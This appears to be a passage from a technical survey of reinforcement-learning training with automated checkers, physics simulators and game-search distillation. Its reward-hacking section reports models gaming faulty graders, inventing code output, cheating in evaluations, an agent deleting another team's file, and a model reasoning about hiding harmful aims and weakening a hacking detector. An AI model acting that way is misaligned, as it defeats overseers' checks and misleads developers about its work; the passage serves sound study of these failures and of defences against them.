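The checker is equally accurate in every row, but on harder problems more of the attempts are wrong, so wrong solutions make up a larger share of those that pass. At a 5% success rate, three in ten examples in the stored dataset would contain a wrong solution. RL is less affected because it also learns from the wrong attempts that the checker rejects, which are 98% of them. Even so, if only one attempt in a group passes, GRPO gives it a large advantage whether or not it is correct.

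For hard problems, avoiding false passes matters most. At a 5% success rate, cutting the false-pass rate f from 2% to 0.2% reduces the wrong share from 30% to 4%, while eliminating false fails only reduces it to 28%.

The formula also helps in interpreting published error rates, because many of them give the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, rather than f. For example, if m is 10%, Rajan's 6.9% implies an f of 6.7% if half of all attempts were correct, but only 1.7% if a fifth were.

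### Errors that a model can learn to use

The calculation assumes that the checker's errors are random. If the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, RL makes that kind more common, and f rises during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training two small models to add several decimal numbers. Under a correct checker, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random checker errors mostly slowed the learning. The researchers then altered the checker to accept any answer containing a chosen word, even if the sum was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that with the word "Certainly", the success rate stalled at 64.3%. With "python", it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, and the model had learned to write something like Python code and then make up the output.

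Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and whether attempts containing it were better or worse than average. A pattern that usually appeared in better attempts led to a plateau. If the pattern appeared in worse attempts, it led to collapse when it was common but disappeared before doing any damage when it was rare.

Loose numerical tolerances, which simulators often need, were also harmful. When the checker accepted any answer within a fixed relative error, f rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 and the model stopped improving. A second checker accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results got worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer comparing the two checkers before training would have chosen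 the second, because its initial error rate was lower.

Systematic false fails did less damage in these experiments. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. Models also cannot exploit some false passes. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhang in which weak tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

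### Reward hacking and wider behaviour

*Reward hacking* is scoring well by exploiting a faulty checker instead of doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

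Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than exploiting a checker. In one case Faisal describes, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file that another team was still using. The rates show that recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat by this definition, but they don't measure how often these models would exploit a faulty reward in training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had attempted it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between cheating and capability, and suggests that training methods matter more. When AISI asked about the attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

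Learning to exploit graders can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or prompts. They then trained it with RL on real Anthropic programming environments that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims. When they set it to work on the study's own code, in 12% of runs it tried to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking.

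Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three remedies were more effective: preventing the exploitation, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during RL that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The last, called *inoculation prompting*, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still exploited the graders more than 99% of the time. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with being a bad actor. Because the researchers chose exploitable environments and told the model about exploits in advance, their rates don't show how often ordinary training would have these effects.

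Stored examples can pass reward hacking on to other models. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models started hacking within 100 steps of RL, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only traces with real solutions to the task prevented this.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those given an empty record.

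### Checks to run before training

The easiest check is to replay cases with known results. The reference solution should pass, an empty or deliberately wrong one should fail, and checking the same attempt twice should give the same verdict. For a game, the developer can run the recorded moves through a fresh copy of the engine and confirm the winner. This would also expose tampering like o3's, because the recorded moves would not produce a win against Stockfish.

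Replaying the reference solution can also reveal faulty tests. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block wrong fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Rajan then asked another language model which new tests would block the wrong fixes. Running the code could check 61 of its "yes" answers, and only 31 were right.

The next check is adversarial testing, in which someone tries to get wrong attempts accepted. The results depend heavily on how capable the attacker is. In Rajan's audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, one model found accepted fixes that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of tasks, and a stronger model did so on 57.8%, though some of these fixes may be valid alternatives. The attacker should therefore be at least as capable as the model being trained. *SWE-ABS* strengthens the checker by generating plausible wrong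 fixes that pass the existing tests and then writing tests that reject them.

Attacks don't find every weakness. Rajan also took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, for example by rescaling them or adding noise. Five of the graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, even though one-shot attacks had beaten none of them. A developer can also plant a known loophole in a task and count how often a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of programming tasks, so that a program can detect the hacking without a human or model judge.

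Someone should also read high-scoring attempts by hand, because successful exploits end up among them. AISI reviews transcripts this way for all its published capability tests. The US standards agency NIST used human reviewers to confirm each successful cheat that its software found, but warns that the software may have missed others. To estimate the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, the reader needs a random sample of them. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true share could still be about 3%, since at that rate one sample in twenty would contain none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A random sample of rejected attempts will show whether the checker is rejecting correct work.

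This reading should continue once training starts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system trained with RL on many public and private environments. Although these were audited before launch, 305 fixes were still merged across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some environments leaked answers to the model, and others shipped with broken tasks.

The last check is a second, independent checker. Suppose two checkers each have an f of 2% and an m of 10%, and an attempt must pass both. If their errors are independent, the combined f is 0.04% and the combined m is 19%. At a 5% success rate, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong falls from 30% to about 1%, but more correct attempts are rejected. As with panels of human judges, adding a checker doesn't help against shared errors. Kohli, whose study Gupta and Joshi include, found that nine language-model judges made such similar errors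 that they were worth about two independent votes. A second checker should therefore work differently from the first, for example by running code where the first compares text.

If the more reliable checker takes too many resources to use on everything, occasional use can still help. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues switched to a correct checker once every ten steps, which mostly eliminated the plateaus. Preventing collapse required a correct checker every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker wrongly accepted.

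## Turning simulator runs into questions with known answers

A physics simulator can supply questions as well as check answers. It records every speed and force in a scene as it runs, so a program can generate a question about any of them and take the answer from the record. This is useful in physics, which has far fewer collections of checked problems than mathematics. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this idea, called Sim2Reason.

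The researchers first tried giving language models the simulator as a tool, but the models often wrote simulator code that failed to run or got the physics wrong. In Sim2Reason, the simulator only produces training questions. The model reads a description in English, reasons in text and gives an answer, without running or seeing the simulation. It gets back only a score for its final answer, so one researcher's statement that the models learn by "observing how the world evolves" is a loose description (quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations*, Lindahl, 2026).

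### From a scene to a question

Placing objects at random would mostly produce nonsensical arrangements, such as a prism balanced on a small block, so the researchers wrote a small description language with three levels. A *body* is a single object, such as a block or a pulley. It has adjustable parameters, a snippet of simulator code and a sentence template that describes it. An *entity* is a group of bodies joined in a physically sensible way, with marked points where other entities can attach. A *scene* is a random selection of entities joined at those points.

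Each body has both code and a sentence describing it, so the program can build the simulation and its English description from the same parts. The program varies only properties that affect the motion. For example, the mass of a hanging block affects it, but the length of the block's string usually doesn't.

MuJoCo, a physics engine, then runs the scene and records quantities such as velocity, energy and string tension. Take a 3 kg block and a 2 kg block that hang from a light string over an ideal pulley, meaning one without mass or friction. They start at rest. The difference in their weights has to accelerate both blocks, so the acceleration is

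a = (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) × 9.81 = 1.96 m/s²

and after 2 seconds each block moves at 3.92 m/s.

This holds only while both blocks hang freely. If the lighter block starts 3 metres below the pulley, it hits the pulley after √(2 × 3/1.96) = 1.75 seconds. MuJoCo's later readings depend on how it handles the collision, which the question doesn't describe. Sim2Reason finds such events by sliding a window along the recorded accelerations. If any reading in the window lies five or more standard deviations from the window's mean, the program keeps only the part of the record before that window. (A single odd reading among n − 1 equal ones lies √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the window needs at least 26 readings for this to work.) In this example, the shortened record could still be used for a question about the speed after one second, but not after two.

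With a longer string, the 2-second record is usable. The program picks a body, a quantity and a time at random and fills in a template. It can do this in three ways:

- **Numeric:** "A 3 kg block and a 2 kg block hang from a light string over an ideal pulley and start from rest. How fast is the 3 kg block moving after 2 seconds?" The answer is 3.92 m/s.
- **Reverse:** "Block A and a 2 kg block hang from a light string over an ideal pulley and start from rest. After 2 seconds, block A is moving downwards at 3.92 m/s. What is its mass?" The answer is 3 kg.
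- **Symbolic:** The same question with masses m₁ and m₂ and time t. The answer is (m₁ − m₂)gt/(m₁ + m₂).

The reverse question needs no new simulation, because it hides a number that the program chose itself.

### What counts as correct

The model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the recorded value. For the numeric question, any answer from 3.73 to 4.12 m/s earns the reward. Rounding g to 10 gives 4.00, which is close enough, but forgetting that the lighter block also has to be accelerated gives 6.54, which is not.

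The tolerance is there because simulators are approximate, and it would cover the error of about 3% in the previous section's thrown-ball example.

But a 5% tolerance isn't equally strict for every question. The reverse question accepts masses from 2.85 to 3.15 kg, which would produce speeds from 3.44 to 4.38 m/s, about 12% either side of the true speed. For a quantity close to zero, such as the speed of a block on a spring just before it turns back, the accepted range is very narrow, and the simulator's error could exceed it.

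A model could also get the right number for our numeric question by working out the distance instead of the speed, whatever tolerance we set. After 2 seconds the block has fallen ½ × 1.96 × 2² = 3.92 metres and is moving at 3.92 m/s. Asking about 3 seconds avoids this, because the speed is then 5.89 m/s and the distance is 8.83 metres.

### The shortcut filter

A model can also get the right number while misunderstanding the scene. To find questions that allow this, Sim2Reason simulates altered copies of each scene, removing an entity in some and replacing a joint with a rigid connection in others. If the answer stays the same in any copy, it discards the question. This removes about 15% of questions.

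The pulley question passes the filter because, without the 2 kg block, the 3 kg block would fall freely and reach 19.6 m/s instead of 3.92 m/s. If we replace the 2 kg block with two 1 kg blocks, one hanging from the other on a second string, the filter would reject the same question, because gluing these two together doesn't change the 3 kg block's speed. A question about the tension in the second string, which is 1 × (9.81 + 1.96) = 11.8 newtons, should pass because the glued copy has no such string.

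Treating the two small blocks as one is correct physics, so the filter discards some questions that a good student would solve properly. This matters little when the simulator can always make more. A shortcut that changes the answer slightly is a bigger problem. Suppose the pulley is a solid disc of 0.4 kg. Spinning it up takes as much force as accelerating another 0.2 kg, so the true speed is 3.77 m/s. A model that leaves out the pulley's mass answers 3.92 m/s, which is 4% too high, and still gets the reward. To catch this, the filter would have to treat answers within 5% of each other as the same.

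Filtering appears to help a lot. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without the filter and tested it on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. Its score rose from 5.68% to 7.14% without the filter and to 13.15% with it. This difference is surprisingly large, given that the filter removed only 15% of the questions. One possible reason is that a weak model fails nearly all the hard questions and so learns nothing from them. The questions it sometimes solves may include many with shortcuts, which would then have much more than 15% of the influence on training. The gap is fewer than five Olympiad questions, though, so its true size is uncertain.

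### What the models gained

The main experiments used only numeric questions and no real physics problems. The training method, GSPO, is similar to GRPO but clips changes in the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. The Qwen2.5 models trained for 200 steps of 32 questions, or about 6,400 questions. Qwen3-30B trained for only 100 steps because it writes much longer answers, so training it requires more compute.

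The researchers tested all five models on 77 Olympiad mechanics problems and 512 mechanics problems from H. C. Verma's textbook *Concepts of Physics*:

| Model | Olympiad before | Olympiad after | Textbook before | Textbook after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% | 44.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% | 50.6% | 53.9% |
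| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 53.9% | 59.0% |

The paper's abstract reports an Olympiad gain of 5 to 10 percentage points, but the table shows gains of 4.4 to 7.5. The Olympiad set has 77 questions, so 4.4 points is about three of them. No single row would be convincing, but every model improved on both sets, and the textbook set is large enough that Qwen3-30B's gain there amounts to 26 questions.

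The results were less consistent in an earlier version of *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, where Qwen2.5-7B gained only 1.3 points on the Olympiad problems and lost 2.4 on the textbook. A 72-billion-parameter model, which the later version leaves out, gained 5.3 points on the Olympiad problems but lost 3.9 on the textbook. The rank correlation between models' scores on simulated and Olympiad questions fell from 0.975 in the earlier version to 0.79 in the later one. That is still high enough for simulated questions to serve as a rough test of physics ability, but the changes between versions suggest that the results for individual models are not very stable.

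Qwen2.5-32B also improved on other tests. Its largest gain was on JEEBench, which uses questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Its score on the mechanics questions rose 17.9 points, from 34.4% to 52.3%. The researchers point out that many of these questions closely resemble the simulated scenes. Gains on two other physics benchmarks were 3.7 and 3.1 points, so the JEEBench result is a poor guide to what the method usually achieves. The model also gained 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on the 2025 AIME, although the training contained no mathematics problems as such.

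### Comparisons with other training data

Training on simulated questions worked about as well as training on real ones. Qwen3-30B scored 40.0% on the Olympiad problems after Sim2Reason, while P1, trained from the same model on more than 5,000 selected physics problems, scored 38.6%, a difference of one question. Sim2Reason also scored about the same as two models trained on mathematics problems when all three started from Qwen2.5-32B. It reached 25.2%, compared with 24.7% for DAPO-32B and 25.5% for LIMO-32B. The paper also reports beating those two models with its 40.0%, but that score came from Qwen3-30B, a stronger starting model.

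With the same RL method, training the 3B model on simulated physics questions raised its physics Olympiad score to 13.15%, while training on DAPO-17K, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, raised it to 9.98%. A mixture of the two reached only 10.35%. The gap between training on simulated physics and training on mathematics was about two questions out of 77.

The type of question made a larger difference. The 3B model scored 7.46% after training on symbolic questions and 5.84% after training on reverse questions, the latter barely above its score before training. Prabhudesai and colleagues don't explain this difference. Symbolic questions didn't help most, even though Olympiad problems often ask for a formula. They may have been too hard at first, since the untrained 3B model solved 3.2% of them and 4.8% of the numeric questions.

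The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen2.5-32B to reproduce 200,000 worked solutions from stronger models, including OpenAI's o3. The model improved slightly on simulated questions, but its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. The researchers suspect that so much imitation moved the model too far from its starting point and made it forget more general skills.

### Questions from video games

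Game code can produce questions in much the same way. *Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its method, Code2Logic, has three steps. The paper illustrates them with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

A language model first writes the game's code, and a person plays the game to find errors. People and language models then design templates for questions and worked analyses. One Sokoban template asks where the player will be after a series of moves. Finally, a language model writes a program called the data engine, which creates random levels, reuses the game's movement code to find the answers, and fills in the templates.

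Suppose the player stands at row 3, column 3, a wall is at row 2, column 1, and the moves are up, left, left, down. The first two moves take the player to row 2, column 2. The wall blocks the third, and the fourth leads to row 3, column 2. The data engine gets this answer by running the moves, and the record of each step becomes the worked analysis. A model that overlooked the wall would answer row 3, column 1.

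The resulting dataset, GameQA, has about 140,000 questions covering 30 games and 158 kinds of task. Some questions ask what is in the picture, others what will happen after certain moves, and others what the best plan is. Building the pipeline took an average of 7.5 hours per game. Once built, it can generate any number of questions for that game, at several levels of difficulty.

The researchers trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from 20 of the games, using GRPO with twelve attempts per question. They then tested the models on all 30 games and on seven outside benchmarks, which cover mathematics with diagrams, charts and general knowledge:

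| Model | Change on the 20 training games | Change on the 10 unseen games | Change on seven outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | +7.2 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | +6.6 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +6.3 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +11.7 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

The gains on outside benchmarks are small but appear in all four models, and they aren't specific to games. Tong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on three geometry and mathematics datasets, using 8,000 questions from each, and it gained between 1.6 and 2.9 points on the same benchmarks. GameQA gave 2.4 points from 5,000 questions, a respectable gain for data with no geometry problems. Adding GameQA to the best mathematics set raised the gain from 2.9 to 3.3 points, but the mixture also had more questions.

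The RL runs rewarded only the final answer, so the worked analyses did not affect these results. Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 examples of the analyses raised scores on the training games by more than 22 points, but all four models lost between 0.8 and 5.4 points on the outside benchmarks. Imitating the physics solutions likewise taught models the training tasks but damaged other abilities.

GameQA could also benefit from a shortcut filter. If no wall or box gets in the player's way, a model can answer the Sokoban question by counting the moves in each direction. The data engine could remove the walls and boxes, run the moves again and discard the question if the player ends up in the same place. About two thirds of the training questions are multiple choice, usually with seven or eight options, so GRPO will sometimes reward lucky guesses. A language model decides whether each answer matches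 the correct one, which can introduce the judging errors described in the previous section.

*EvolveScaler* (2026) uses a similar operation to create questions. A language model writes a program that simulates a changing situation, and running the program determines the answers. To ask what would have happened without certain events, the system deletes them and reruns the rest.

Each GameQA question is about a single image, so the models never play the games. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, trains on simulators that the models can experiment with. One AI agent designs the possible actions, observations and scoring rules, and another writes the code. The developers then check that each simulator behaves consistently and doesn't reveal the hidden values that the models are supposed to discover.

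### What a simulator can't supply

A simulator can only produce answers about processes that someone has programmed into it. Prabhudesai and colleagues had to extend MuJoCo to simulate planets attracting each other by gravity and rockets losing mass as they burn fuel. Their scenes cover mostly mechanics, with a little electromagnetism, and they leave thermodynamics and most other physics to future work. They also warn that a model may learn simulator assumptions that don't hold in the real world.

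Language models can help widen the range of problems that can be simulated. The researchers chose three exam problems that their description language couldn't express and asked an AI agent to simulate them. The agent succeeded with one when it worked directly in MuJoCo's code. When it could add new entities to the description language, it succeeded with all three after minor corrections.

Training can also help with problems outside the simulator, though the evidence is thin. In one exam problem, the task is to find how fast a rocket must leave the Earth to escape the gravity of both the Earth and the Sun. Qwen2.5-32B solved it in none of eight attempts before training and in four of eight afterwards. In one of the successful solutions, printed in the earlier version of the paper, the trained model correctly combined the energies needed to escape each body, whereas the original model had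 added the two speeds. But the trained model used a remembered value of 42 km/s for the speed needed to escape the Sun instead of calculating it from the numbers in the problem, which give 11.2 × √12 = 38.8 km/s. Both values lead to the same multiple-choice option.

The project page for *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* suggests that the method would work in any field with a reliable simulator, such as fluid dynamics. Outside well-understood physics, it can be hard to know whether a simulator is reliable. *SimAuthor* (2026), which has AI models write scientific simulators, gives the example of a program that generates the breathing sounds of patients with lung disease. Such a program has no single correct version, and no unit test can show that its output is scientifically adequate. Questions made from it would have definite answers, but those answers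 could be wrong about real patients.

Running a simulator also doesn't show which questions are worth asking. Sim2Reason picks them at random, and one of its examples is to find the velocity of the second block of a spring system after 5.44 seconds. Olympiad problems involve more revealing quantities, such as the smallest push that would let a satellite escape from its orbit. In the pulley scene, a good teacher might ask how hard the pulley pulls on its support. The string's tension is 23.5 newtons on each side, so the pulley pulls with a total of 47.1 newtons, but the two blocks together weigh 49.1 newtons. The support carries less than their weight because the heavier block is accelerating downwards, and explaining this takes more understanding than computing a speed. MuJoCo records the tension, but each question made from the templates is about a single recorded quantity, so a person would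 have to think of the comparison and write a template for it.

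## Turning game search into written reasoning

At every turn, a game-playing search program tries several moves, works out likely replies and estimates how each line of play will turn out. It then plays one move and normally discards the analysis. If a language model is trained only on the moves played, its training data doesn't show which alternatives came close or what was wrong with them. Several research groups have turned the discarded analysis into training text, keeping different amounts of it.

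### What a search leaves behind

Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, builds a tree of positions through repeated *simulations*. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. A neural network estimates who is winning there and which moves look promising. The program adds the position to the tree and includes the estimate of who is winning in a running average for each move on the path to it.

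On the way down, the program always takes the move with the highest score. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the formula that MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, uses for this score:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)) × (c₁ + log((N + c₂ + 1)/c₂))

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, P(a) is the probability the network gave it before the search, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves. Everything after Q(a) is a bonus for promising moves that the search has rarely tried. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much the program explores. MuZero uses 1.25 and 19,652, which makes the last bracket about 1.25 in a short search.

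Suppose a program has run 50 simulations over three moves, with values on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win):

| Move | Simulations | Network's probability | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| B | 15 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The next simulation would try A. C has the largest bonus, but it isn't large enough to make up for C's poor results so far.

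When the simulations run out, the program turns the counts into a policy:

π(a) = n(a)^(1/T) / Σ n(b)^(1/T)

The sum covers all legal moves, and T is a temperature. At T = 1, each move's probability is its share of the simulations, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A lower temperature gives more probability to the most simulated move, so T = 0.5 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Counts are steadier than average values, because a move tried only once or twice can have a high average by luck.

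AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict these shares. They show that B was a serious alternative and C was not, but they don't show why. Any explanation is in the lines of play stored further down the tree, where few people could read it. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) use a language model to answer people's questions from a search's counts and value estimates. When the tree holds too little evidence for an answer, their system extends the tree.

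### Copying the whole search

The simplest way to make training text from a search is to write all of it down. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this for Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one example, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. A clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The written search tries five first steps and five continuations of each. It lists 30 intermediate results before it reaches a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

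The researchers trained one small model on 500,000 clean solutions and another on 500,000 searches by twelve simple programs. Only 57% of those searches found an answer, but the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. Training the search model further, either on its own correct searches or with RL, added five or six percentage points.

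The comparison favours the search-trained model, though, because it writes far more text for each problem. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computing. One model wrote a single long search, while the other made many short attempts and succeeded if any of them passed the check. The short attempts did better on Countdown, and the long search did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. This is probably partly because of the size of the puzzles. Four-number Countdown has only 1,152 possible search paths, so repeated guessing has a good chance of finding a solution. The Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells, and one wrong digit makes an attempt fail.

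Qin and colleagues also found that the Countdown model had copied the faults of its examples. It made many mistakes before solving problems on which the original search program had also made many, whereas the model trained without search examples usually found its solutions within ten attempts. Training on 32 different search strategies helped the first model, but it still did worse than the second. Leaving one intermediate step out of each written search brought the two roughly level, apparently because the first model could do that step without writing it.

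Training on full searches had a clear advantage when RL followed. GRPO improved the model trained on them at every computing budget. The other model got better on its first attempt but worse at finding a solution over many attempts. So a written search that looks wasteful after SFT may still be a good starting point for RL.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) repairs a failed search by inserting steps from a known solution into the model's own attempt and letting the model continue from there. The repaired text stays close to what the model would have written by itself, and it keeps the exploration that came before the correct step as context.

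*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) applied full searches to chess. The researchers trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on game text alone to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each. They then added search in two ways. In *external* search, a separate program runs the tree search and calls the model to evaluate positions. This raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2923 to 3209 with 2,000 simulations per move.

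In *internal* search, the model writes the tree itself in a single response. It was trained on trees up to three moves deep, with values from Stockfish. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look, and the model produced a tree of the right shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. It played better when it wrote larger trees. In one position, its first estimate favoured a queen move to d6, but after writing out the three best lines one move further, it found the only winning move. This model handles only game notation and can't explain anything in English, which is a drawback for teaching general reasoning.

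Length is the main obstacle to copying searches. A Countdown search with five numbers can be 60,000 tokens long. A chess tree with five options at each of three levels contains 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 positions below the starting one. Trees of this size didn't fit, so Schultz and colleagues had to leave them out of their training data.

### Summarising one decision

Molfetta and colleagues keep only a short comparison. Their method, Self-Play Search Distillation (SPSD), starts with four small games: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello, and Tic-Tac-Chess, in which pieces on a tic-tac-toe board move like queens. For each game, they train a search program, called the expert, through self-play with expert iteration.

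The expert then plays both sides of new games. Each game begins with up to eight random moves, because the expert would otherwise play the same game every time. At each selected position, the expert runs 50 simulations and saves a record of the position, the legal moves, its chosen move, the share of simulations for each move, the estimated value of the position, and the lines of play behind up to eight of the moves.

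Another program restores each position in the game's own code and replays the saved lines. If the board or the legal moves don't match the record, or the chosen move fails, it discards the whole record. If only an alternative fails, it drops that alternative.

The program next writes a comparison of the chosen move with the alternative that had the most simulations, but only if the chosen move's value is at least 0.05 higher or the replay shows that it leads to a better final result. In the three-move example above, A would just qualify against B. The comparison may include one reply by the opponent. It contains no search statistics, and it mentions a win, loss or draw only when the replay reaches one.

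The resulting text can contain very little reasoning. In one Connect Four example, the finished text states that column 4 is better than the tempting column 7 and that the game continues after a reply in column 1, but it gives no reason for preferring column 4.

A second Connect Four example in the paper has a livelier explanation and recommends column d, but on the printed board the player could win immediately by completing a diagonal in column b. The board also has seven Xs and five Os with X to move, which can't happen in a real game, so the example is presumably an illustration and not an actual record. Column d would still pass the legality check, because replaying a line only establishes that its moves are legal and what they lead to. The judgement that one move is better than another comes from the expert's search.

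One in five examples is a question about the position instead of the best move. The six types of question include what occupies a square, how many immediate wins the opponent has, and what a square will contain after a certain move. The game code computes the answers. The four games supply 15,600 examples in total.

The researchers tried two ways of training on them. The first is ordinary SFT on the expert text. The second, *on-policy self-distillation*, uses two copies of the model. The student sees only the board and writes its own answer. The teacher is a frozen copy that also has the expert text in its prompt. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The paper's formula for the gap between the two is

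Σ q(u) × log(q(u)/p(u))

where q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible token u. If the teacher favours column 4 over column 7 by 80% to 20% and the student has them at 40% and 60%, the gap is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33. It is zero when the two agree. SFT shows the model only what the expert text contains, whereas self-distillation corrects it at points that its own answers reach, including those after a mistake.

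The main result is for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training. After self-distillation on the search records, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training data contained no mathematics problems. Its win rate on 15 games not used in training rose from 15% to 45%.

### How much the search contributed

As a control, Molfetta and colleagues kept the self-distillation procedure the same but replaced the expert with a bot that follows fixed rules and does no search. The bot's training texts contain only a move and a checked fact about it, for example that it completes a line of four.

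| Model | Maths before | Maths, rule bot | Maths, search | Wins before | Wins, rule bot | Wins, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking disabled | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking enabled | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The rule bot produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained in mathematics, and the search added the other 2.7. For the other models, the differences between search and the rule bot were +0.4, +0.1 and −0.1 points. These results give little support to the idea that comparing moves in board games teaches a model to compare steps in a proof.

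Something else must explain most of the gain. One possibility is the answer format. Both the games and the mathematics tests require a final answer in a box, and a base model may just have needed practice at ending with one. Another is that the teacher copy ran with its thinking mode enabled while the student's was disabled, so the student may have picked up reasoning habits unrelated to the expert text. Training on boxed answers to simple questions unrelated to games would help separate these explanations.

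Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled had room to improve in mathematics, although the paper describes it as close to saturation. Its average includes scores of 62.0% on the 2025 AIME and 59.2% on Minerva Math. Llama-3.1-8B had even more room to improve but didn't.

SFT did worse than self-distillation on the games. It lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's share of legal moves from 65.0% to 34.9%, although the model's mathematics score rose to 30.3. With thinking enabled, Qwen3-8B's share of legal moves fell from 100% to 30.6% and its win rate from 53.7% to 16.4%, while its mathematics score barely changed. But Llama-3.1-8B's share of legal moves rose from 90% to 100%.

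The game results also rest on few matches, though the paper doesn't state how many. Apart from the Qwen3-8B runs with thinking enabled, all the win rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 matches per model. If so, the rise from 15% to 45% is from three wins to nine, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The search-trained model would have won two more matches than the one trained on the rule bot.

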